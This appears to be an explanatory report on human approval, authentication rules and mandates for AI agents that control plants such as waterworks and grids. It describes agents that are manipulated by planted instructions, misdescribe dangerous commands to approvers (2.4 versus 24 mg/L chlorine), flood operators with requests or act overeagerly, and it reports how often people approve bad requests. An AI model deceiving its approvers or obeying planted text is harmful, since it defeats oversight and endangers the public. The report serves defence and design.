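Suppose the dosing agent prepares a command to raise chlorine from 2.0 to 2.4 mg/L and sends the operator the message "Routine adjustment to restore disinfectant levels. Approve?" The message doesn't include the new level, so an operator who taps "yes" can't tell from it whether the command sets 2.4 or 24 mg/L. An agent following planted instructions could send the same message with either command.

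European payment rules deal with a similar problem. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the payer must see the amount and the payee, the approval code works only for that amount and payee, and changing either cancels the code.

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes a stricter format for AI agents. It is one company's draft and not an adopted standard, but it shows what an approval needs to contain. At the waterworks, it could work like this:

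1. The agent submits the command as structured data: dosing line 1, chlorine set point, from 2.0 to 2.4.
2. Approval software that the agent can't alter builds the operator's screen from that data and not from the agent's description.
3. The operator signs a digital fingerprint of the command with a key that only the operator holds, such as a hardware key unlocked by a PIN.
4. The gateway computes the fingerprint again from the command it is about to run. It refuses the command if the fingerprints differ, if the approval has expired (after 15 minutes in Schrock's example) or if somebody has already used it.

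This signature covers the dose, unlike the one in step-up authentication, so malware can't change 2.4 to 24 after the operator signs. But malware that controls the operator's screen might still display 2.4 while requesting a signature for 24. Schrock acknowledges this limit, and also that a signature doesn't prove the person understood the command.

Like a permission check, an approval can be out of date by the time the command runs. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend preparing a new request if anything the reviewer saw has changed, for example if the flow has halved since the operator approved a value of 2.4.

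The screen also needs to show the expected effect, because most people can't tell what an exact command like "write 24 to register 40" will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. A plant would need a model of the process to predict the level at which chlorine will settle and when, and the agent shouldn't supply that prediction.

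### What a second approver adds

Schrock's format can require several people to sign the same request, and whoever proposed a command can't approve it. But the proposer is normally the agent, so a dishonest operator could tell the agent to propose a change and then personally approve it. The plant should therefore also exclude the person who gave the agent the task from approving the command.

Two-person approval helps against a stolen key or a single malicious insider, since an attacker needs two people's keys. Its value against mistakes depends on how independently the two people check. If each misses 24 percent of bad commands and the misses are unrelated, both miss about 6 percent. If the second person signs because the first one did, the figure stays at 24 percent. The two should therefore check without seeing each other's answer. There seems to be no study of how much a second approver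 helps with an agent's commands. The requirement also means that an operator alone on a night shift would have to wake a second person to approve a command.

ASD's ACSC suggests that several agents could approve moderately risky actions, with a person also approving high-stakes ones. Extra agents are cheaper than a second operator, but the same planted text may mislead every agent built on the same model.

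### How often people approve bad requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent in August. These rates alone don't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless.

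The August article also describes a much more informative experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had an interest in human reviewers doing badly, because it was arguing for an automated reviewer, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also had no project of their own at risk. An operator who would have to answer for a chlorine overdose would presumably check commands more carefully. But low stakes don't explain the fall during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure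 personally.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed and 3 percent of its individual requests. Many of those plans were probably rejected because of preference rather than danger. Still, a plant could reasonably ask for one approval of "clean filter 2", with the steps listed, instead of six approvals of valve movements.

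Approvals given out of fatigue can also mislead whoever later sets permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness rather than preference. A hundred approvals in a row are therefore weak evidence that a command is safe to automate.

Better approval screens do help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers reviewed requests from an office agent. Each volunteer saw one of four screens and made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, some only in combination with earlier steps.

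| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

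The difference between the last two rows is uncertain. After adjustment, the data are consistent with anything from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the bad requests, and half the requests they saw were bad. An operator who sees one bad request in a thousand will probably be less alert.

The participants also saw correct statements of the consequences. In a separate test, the monitor Hossain and colleagues built to work out those consequences found 89.2 percent of violations. When it misses one, the reviewer's screen shows no sign of the violation.

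Hiding the agent's explanation from the reviewer may also help. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer did worse on a set of overeager actions when it could read the agent's messages and tool results. The reviewer now sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Human reviewers may react differently, but an explanation written by a manipulated agent could mislead them too.

### Would plant operators do better?

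Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some reason to expect less of it from operators than from paid testers. All four of the surveyed studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Three other studies with such experts found much weaker evidence of bias.

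Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the very experienced.

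Training may help. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 US Military Academy cadets a target-identification task that 702 members of the public had also done. The cadets were less prone to follow wrong advice, though the comparison can't prove that training was the reason. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently accurate. Approvers may therefore be least attentive when an agent is nearly always right.

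*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an experiment with a task closer to running a plant, in which people steered a ship and had to avoid collisions. They got advice from an aid that the researchers had programmed to be wrong more often on harder problems, as they thought real automation would be. If a plant's agent also errs more on harder problems, its bad commands will tend to come when the operator finds it hardest to tell what is right.

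*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that people used an automated aid's advice more accurately and reached correct decisions faster when they could see the reasoning behind it, while the aid's confidence ratings made no net difference. But a manipulated agent could give a convincing reason for a bad command, so a plant shouldn't count on explanations to make approval work.

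Direct evidence from control rooms is scarce. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, as they handled faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant with four levels of support, the highest of which included AI advice. The study measured outcomes such as recovery time and the accuracy of adjustments, but not how often people accepted wrong advice. How often experienced plant operators would approve an agent's bad command is still unknown.

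### The daily load

Microsoft's network agents carried out about 450 operations a day. If a plant's agents did the same and a person had to approve every operation, a request would arrive every 3.2 minutes around the clock. At 30 seconds each, the approvals would take 3.75 hours a day. Thirty seconds is realistic for a careful look, since people needed 33 to 39 seconds with the two fullest screens. At 16 seconds each, the approvals would take two hours, but 16 seconds was the median time for the screen with which people approved 55 percent of bad requests.

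ISA-18.2, an alarm-management standard used in control rooms, treats about 150 alarms a day per operator as probably acceptable and about 300 as the most that is manageable. If an operator had to approve every command, the approval requests would be one and a half times that maximum, before counting the actual alarms.

If only 2 percent of the operations are high-risk, nine requests a day remain. An operator could spend five minutes on each, or 45 minutes in total.

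Reviewing fewer commands can catch more of the bad ones, depending on how well the plant sorts them:

share of bad commands caught = share sorted as high-risk × share of those that the approver refuses

Suppose operators who review every command refuse 14 percent of bad ones, as the paid testers did, and operators who review nine requests a day refuse 76 percent, as the volunteers with the best screen did. If the sorting puts 80 percent of bad commands in the high-risk group, selective review catches 61 percent of all bad commands. It does better than reviewing everything as long as the high-risk group contains more than about 18 percent of bad commands. These figures are only a rough guide because the two refusal rates come from very different experiments, but the gap between the rates is large.

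The agent must not decide which commands are routine, since a manipulated agent could label a bad command routine. The plant should also limit how many requests an agent can send. Otherwise an attacker who controls the agent could wear the operator down with requests, as attackers do with repeated push prompts.

### When there is no time to ask

Approval is useful only if the process can safely wait for an answer. If a tank is 96 percent full and filling by 1 percent a minute, it will overflow in four minutes, which is enough time for an operator at the screen to approve closing the inlet. A protection relay that has to act within milliseconds can't wait for approval. Automatic protection has to handle such cases, including every emergency shutdown.

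A person can approve a range for routine adjustments in advance. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a mandate, a statement that a person signs with an ordinary passkey. It states which actions an agent may take, which need fresh approval, whether the agent may delegate, and when the mandate expires. Each later request shows whether the agent is acting within the mandate or a person approved that specific action.

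At the start of a shift, an operator might sign a mandate that lets the agent keep chlorine between 1.8 and 2.2 mg/L for eight hours. The agent can then react within seconds, and the operator makes one decision per shift, with time to think about it. But the operator has to decide before knowing what conditions will be like during the shift. The mandate should therefore lapse if conditions leave the range the operator assumed, for example if a storm makes the incoming water muddy.

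The plant also needs a fallback for when the mandate lapses or nobody answers an approval request. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend setting thresholds at which a process returns to conventional automation or manual control. For chlorine, the old control loop could take over and hold the last set point an operator approved. Manual control works only if operators still know how to run the process, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode that skill.

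### Giving the approver something to check against

An approver who sees only the agent's data can't detect that the data is wrong. If a faulty sensor reads 1.2 mg/L of chlorine when the true level is 2.0 mg/L, the agent's request to add more looks sensible on every screen that uses the same sensor. The approver needs a second sensor or a hand-held test kit, and the time to use it.

It also helps if operators form their own view first. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this effect in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. People who saw the model's answers adopted wrong ones more often than not, while people who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's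 answers showed no such pattern. An approval screen could show the chlorine trend and ask the operator for a set point before revealing the agent's. This would be too slow for 450 requests a day but reasonable for nine.

Refusing should also take no more work than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. An interface that lets operators approve with one tap but makes them fill in a form to refuse encourages approval.

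Human approval is well suited to loading a new program onto a controller, which happens rarely and can usually wait a day. A second engineer can compare the new program with the old one and run it on a spare controller. Approval works poorly for small changes to chlorine levels because they are frequent and look alike.

A plant can also test how often its operators approve bad requests by occasionally inserting a fake one that the software will never carry out. One fake a week gives 52 results a year. If operators approve most of the fakes, the plant should tighten the agent's permissions and stop relying on approval to catch real bad requests.

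## What rules require, and what mandates have changed

Several binding rules in the United States and the European Union require MFA for people who connect to plants remotely. These rules place far fewer requirements on the commands that programs send, and government guidance on AI in plants is voluntary. A company could follow both the rules and the guidance and still let an AI agent send any value to a pump.

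### Who has to use MFA

The North American grid standards are among the oldest of these rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and they become binding in the United States when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. They class computer systems as high, medium or low impact by how much their loss could disrupt the high-voltage grid. Since 2016, the standard CIP-005 has required companies to use MFA when a person connects remotely to a high-impact system, or to a medium-impact system that outside networks can reach.

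Most systems are low-impact, so their owners don't have to use MFA. They follow a lighter standard, whose current version, CIP-003-9, took effect on 1 April 2026. It newly requires owners to be able to identify a supplier's remote connections, cut them off and detect malicious traffic in them (Folkerth, 2026, *CIP low impact from the ground up*). Owners had three years to prepare, partly because there are so many low-impact systems, as Utility Dive reported.

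FERC approved the next version in March 2026, in *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11*. Owners will have to authenticate remote users and protect their passwords in transit, but a password alone can be enough to authenticate a user. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) notes that the new version suggests MFA but doesn't make it enforceable. NERC's *CIP-003-11 Implementation Plan* (2024) gives owners 36 months to comply, which puts the deadline around the middle of 2029.

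NERC now wants to require MFA for remote access to low-impact systems too. According to *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), the team working on this was due to start on 8 May 2026. In October 2022, a NERC review recommended authenticating remote users at low-impact sites, a simpler measure than MFA that will have taken almost seven years to become mandatory. At the same pace, MFA would become mandatory at these sites in late 2032.

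Pipelines got their rules faster. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began issuing cyber security directives in 2021 in response to the Colonial Pipeline attack, according to its parent department, DHS. TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) applies to the oil and gas pipelines and liquefied gas facilities that the agency has designated. Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025) summarises the version that replaced it in May 2025. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* estimates that only about 100 operators are involved.

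Industrial Cyber's *Network segmentation, MFA among cybersecurity measures laid down in TSA Security Directive* reports that these operators must adopt either MFA or other controls that, together with a password, reduce the risk as much. For an old controller that can't handle a second factor, an operator might propose keeping it in a locked room with a badge reader and no remote connection.

The US Coast Guard's rule on maritime cyber security took effect in July 2025. It covers US-flagged ships, and ports and offshore facilities that must have security plans. Owners must use MFA on password-protected IT systems and on remotely accessible OT. They must also change default passwords before using equipment, or put other protections in place if that isn't feasible. They have until July 2027 to submit their cyber security plans.

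In the EU, the NIS2 directive required member states to adopt laws by October 2024 covering most medium and large operators in sectors such as energy, water and transport. These operators must use MFA or continuous authentication "where appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to the operator and the national regulator. The directive binds companies only through national law, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not fully reported the laws implementing it.

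None of these rules insists on phishing-resistant authentication, so a password and a one-time code would generally satisfy them.

### What IEC 62443 asks at each security level

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. It is voluntary unless a contract or a law refers to it. Plant operators divide their equipment into zones and choose a target security level from 1 to 4 for each zone, based on the kind of attacker they want it to withstand. IEC 62443-3-3 lists the system requirements for each level, which include all the requirements of the levels below it.

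| Level | Attacker | People | Programs and devices | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone careless or curious | Authenticate every user | No requirement to authenticate | Enforce them for people |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple tools | A unique identity for each user | Authenticate them | Enforce them for programs and devices too, and assign people's by role |
| 3 | A skilled attacker who knows control systems | MFA from untrusted networks | A unique identity for each | Let a supervisor override them temporarily |
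| 4 | A skilled attacker with large resources | MFA from every network | As level 3 | Require two approvals for actions with serious consequences |

IEC 62443 introduces its requirements in almost the reverse order of the laws. A plant that aims for level 2 doesn't need MFA for its staff, but it must authenticate an AI agent and enforce the agent's permissions. This makes the standard more useful than most of the binding rules for a plant connecting an agent. But the permissions can still be coarse, such as write access to the dosing controller with no limit on the dose.

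The standard also advises against dual approval where an immediate response is necessary for safety, such as an emergency shutdown.

### Rules for people, and programs that connect

NERC's definition of the remote access that needs MFA covers access by a person and excludes "system-to-system process communications". Suppose a supplier's AI agent, running in a cloud data centre, sends a new output target to a power station's server every five minutes. The MFA requirement in CIP-005 doesn't apply because nobody logs in, though it would apply to an engineer who connected from home to make the same change once.

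It makes sense to leave programs out of an MFA rule, but the rules require little of them instead. CIP-005 requires companies to be able to see and cut off suppliers' system-to-system connections. The pipeline directive calls for least privilege, the Coast Guard rule requires it for privileged accounts, and NIS2 requires policies on access control. An inspector could apply any of these to an agent. But none specifies limits on the values an agent can set or how fast it can change them, so it would be hard to penalise a company whose agent is allowed to set a generator's output anywhere between zero and full power.

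Folkerth's advice on suppliers also works quite well for AI agents. CIP-003-9 doesn't define "vendor", so he recommends treating anyone from outside the company as one unless they have had the same background screening and training as an employee and use a company-managed laptop. A supplier's AI agent meets none of these conditions. If it is treated as a vendor, the standard would require the owner of a low-impact site to know when the agent is connected and be able to disconnect it.

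Grid companies don't seem to regard attacks on AI as urgent. Buchanan reports a 2025 survey with 88 responses that ranked the targeting of AI tools 18th out of 21 security risks and "Insufficient low-impact security" 12th.

### Guidance and laws written for AI

In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC published the guidance on AI in OT that includes the Purdue mapping. They advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Logs should record an AI system under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines.

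The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system and the system has no persistent access to the plant. For example, a forecasting service could receive tank levels every minute without being able to open a connection to the plant. This suits systems that read data or make recommendations. An agent that issues commands from outside needs a connection into the plant, so a plant that follows the advice would have to run the agent on site or open that connection only when needed.

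ASD's ACSC published the second text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, in May 2026. It deals with agents built on language models, mainly in IT, and recommends separate identities for agents, least privilege, and human approval before any high-impact action. It recommends that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Agents should be unable to change their own privileges or write to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

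The May guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than most company plans for agents. Taken literally, it would rule out an agent that doses chlorine.

Neither text names MFA, for staff or for agents. The May guidance calls for "strong authentication" and for fresh cryptographic proof from an agent before every privileged call, which is probably the best equivalent of MFA for a program. The omission matters more for the people who approve an agent's actions, because if an operator can approve a high-impact command after logging in with only a password, anyone who steals that password can too. The December guidance comes closest to closing this gap by recommending that new remote connections go through the plant's existing buffer network or jump host, which may already require MFA.

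Both texts are advice. The December one includes a disclaimer that it imposes no requirements and that anyone who follows it does so voluntarily.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for plants haven't started. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier must manage the system's risks, make it keep logs, protect it against outsiders who try to alter its behaviour, and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. The operator must keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the system. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force that July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review.

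The Act doesn't explicitly require MFA either. It may also not cover some systems that can cause physical harm. Its introductory text lists water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component. An agent that schedules pumps to save electricity has no safety function, and whether it counts as a safety component would probably depend on whether its failure could endanger people or property.

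Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act mostly limits government restrictions on computing, but one section covers AI systems that control critical infrastructure, wholly or in part. Whoever deploys such a system must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The law requires this policy only after deployment. It sets no rule on logins or permissions, so a plant could comply with a written policy alone.

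### Do mandates change what plants do?

The most relevant evidence comes from the power grid, where MFA is mandatory in some parts of the industry and optional in others. NERC reports that companies have implemented MFA where CIP-005 requires it. At low-impact sites, where it is optional, many remote connections lack it, especially those run by an equipment maker or outside operator. This difference is consistent with the mandate having worked.

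One would also expect this pattern if large companies simply bought better security. High-impact systems include the biggest control centres, whose owners have security teams and might well have adopted MFA by now without a rule. NERC gives no counts and acknowledges that objective data on how widely companies had implemented controls was often unavailable. It was also arguing for a wider mandate. The comparison is decent evidence that a mandate gets MFA installed, but it does not measure how many break-ins this prevented.

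Audits have a similar limit. FERC staff publish lessons from their audits of grid companies, and have repeatedly found that most of the practices they examined met the standards, along with some possible violations. This shows that companies mostly comply when somebody checks. Folkerth warns that auditors may ask for proof of compliance on any date in an audit period of up to six years, so a company can't rely on fixing its firewall shortly before the audit.

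Violation records don't clearly show whether mandates have changed companies' behaviour. In 2019 a utility that NERC didn't name agreed to pay a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of the security standards. This could mean that the standards had failed to change the company's behaviour for years, or that enforcement was finally changing it. More thorough inspections can also increase the number of recorded violations.

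The US water sector shows that many operators can fail to follow a law when few people check. Since 2018, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people have had to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and prepare emergency plans. In May 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that over 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating these basic requirements. Inspectors found unchanged default passwords, single logins shared by all staff, and former employees who still had access.

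The EPA figure is strong evidence of poor compliance among the inspected systems, but those systems may not be typical. The law requires an assessment and a plan, not MFA. A waterworks could comply with or violate it regardless of how good its passwords are, so the figure doesn't show how well a direct MFA mandate would work.

Insurers impose something close to a private mandate, because many won't sell cyber cover to a company without MFA. They can also go to court to cancel a policy, as Travelers, a US insurer, did in 2022 after a ransomware attack on its client International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. Travelers argued that the company had claimed to use MFA for remote and administrative access but actually had it only on its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The insurer's questionnaire had evidently not led the company to install MFA beyond the firewall,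 though the case may have persuaded other companies to answer more carefully.

In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' security questionnaires with their claims. Companies that had MFA on all their important logins were 1.4 times less likely to have a successful attack than those that didn't, a reduction of about 29 percent. Microsoft's 99 percent figure is much higher, but it covered only account takeovers. Marsh McLennan's data come from companies in general and rely on their own answers, some of which were presumably as inaccurate as the one Travelers received.

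Nobody seems to have published a comparison of break-in rates at similar plants with and without an MFA mandate. There is reasonable evidence that a specific rule with regular inspections gets MFA installed, but only indirect evidence that this reduces break-ins.

### Why advice may not be enough

Supporters of mandates can point to how long the gaps have lasted. Agencies have advised plants for years to change default passwords, but attackers are still using them, including in Poland and Pennsylvania. Changing a password is one of the cheapest measures, and if plants don't do even that voluntarily, more advice probably won't get them to install MFA.

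A more basic argument is that the people who pay for a safeguard are often not the ones who benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a waterworks serves 50,000 people and a day without water costs each of them $20. An attack that stops the supply for a day costs residents $1 million, while the utility loses $50,000 in repairs and unsold water. If MFA cuts the yearly chance of such an attack from 2 percent to 1 percent, it saves residents an average of $10,000 a year and the utility $500. At a cost of $34,000, MFA would pay for itself in under four years if residents' savings were the measure, but in 68 years for the utility. With numbers like these, it would be rational for the utility not to buy MFA.

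FERC approved CIP-003-11 because a coordinated attack on many low-impact systems could do far more damage than the loss of any one of them. The owner of a single small wind farm has little reason to spend money on preventing that wider damage, because the farm alone can't cause or stop it.

Two individuals, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC that the new standard was too weak because it would require companies to detect malicious traffic but not to respond to it in time. Ravnitzky also wanted FERC to require network segmentation, or an equivalent protection, to stop intruders from moving from a small site to a more important one. FERC didn't add such requirements, citing the response plans that companies must already have and NERC's further work. The main utility associations supported the standard as written, so the industry doesn't oppose every mandate.

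### What a mandate can cost

FERC estimated that CIP-003-11 will cost each small company $33,938, including $14,938 for paperwork over three years. For a utility with 2,000 customers, that is about $17 per customer. FERC doesn't consider this a significant economic impact, and for most utilities it probably isn't. But a two-person utility also has to find the time, and the paperwork alone takes an estimated 154 hours, nearly four working weeks for one person.

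Paperwork makes up 44 percent of that cost, which gives some support to the complaint that mandates produce compliance on paper. Inspectors do need records, though, because they can't otherwise see last year's firewall settings. The pipeline directives appear to require even more administration. TSA estimates 80,231 hours a year for 100 operators, or about 800 hours each. A large pipeline company can absorb that work, but a small waterworks under the same rule would need to hire someone.

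To address the cost, Haddad proposed helping small utilities as well as regulating them, through shared security services and a federal task force. FERC replied that the task force was outside the scope of its decision. Shared services are still a good idea, because 50 small utilities could share one well-run login gateway more cheaply than each could build its own.

Old equipment justifies exceptions to the mandate, but not dropping it. NERC accepts that some OT can't use MFA for technical or safety reasons, particularly on legacy systems and during emergencies, but still proposes it as the baseline wherever feasible. The pipeline directive allows equivalent controls instead. Operators could call almost anything equivalent, so this approach depends on inspectors who understand industrial plants.

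A badly written rule could also lock operators out when they need to act. The Coast Guard's rule avoids one form of this problem by requiring accounts to lock after repeated failed logins on IT systems but not on OT systems. A mandate for MFA on remote access carries less risk than one for every control-room screen, because staff on site can still operate the equipment if the remote login fails, though someone may have to drive to an unstaffed site.

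A detailed rule for AI agents written today could also be out of date before it takes effect. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, told the American Public Power Association that the grid's "operating environment is evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development". That risk is a strong objection to prescribing particular products or protocols, but a weaker one to requiring that every program with write access have its own identity and a limit it can't change, because that requirement would make sense whatever model the plant uses.

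### How the US water requirement ended

The EPA tried to make water cyber security compulsory in March 2023. States inspect public water systems every few years, and the agency issued a memorandum that interpreted its existing rules as requiring these inspections to cover the cyber security of OT. If an inspector found a significant deficiency, the state would have to make the utility fix it. The EPA's optional checklist for inspectors covered default passwords and MFA for remote access to OT.

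Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court, and two water utility associations joined them. They argued that the EPA lacked the authority to create a new duty and had done so without the public consultation that the law requires. They also objected to the cost for small systems. The court suspended the requirement in July 2023 while it considered the case, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

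The court never decided who was right, so a water mandate might still be lawful, but the case shows that an agency takes a risk when it stretches an old law to cover a new problem. Congress could remove much of that risk by giving a regulator clear authority, as it did for the grid in 2005. The American Water Works Association, one of the two associations in the lawsuit, has since backed a bill to create a body for water modelled on NERC, in which utilities would help write binding standards and the EPA would approve them. Utilities would probably find such standards more workable, but judging by NERC's record, they could wait years for the first one.
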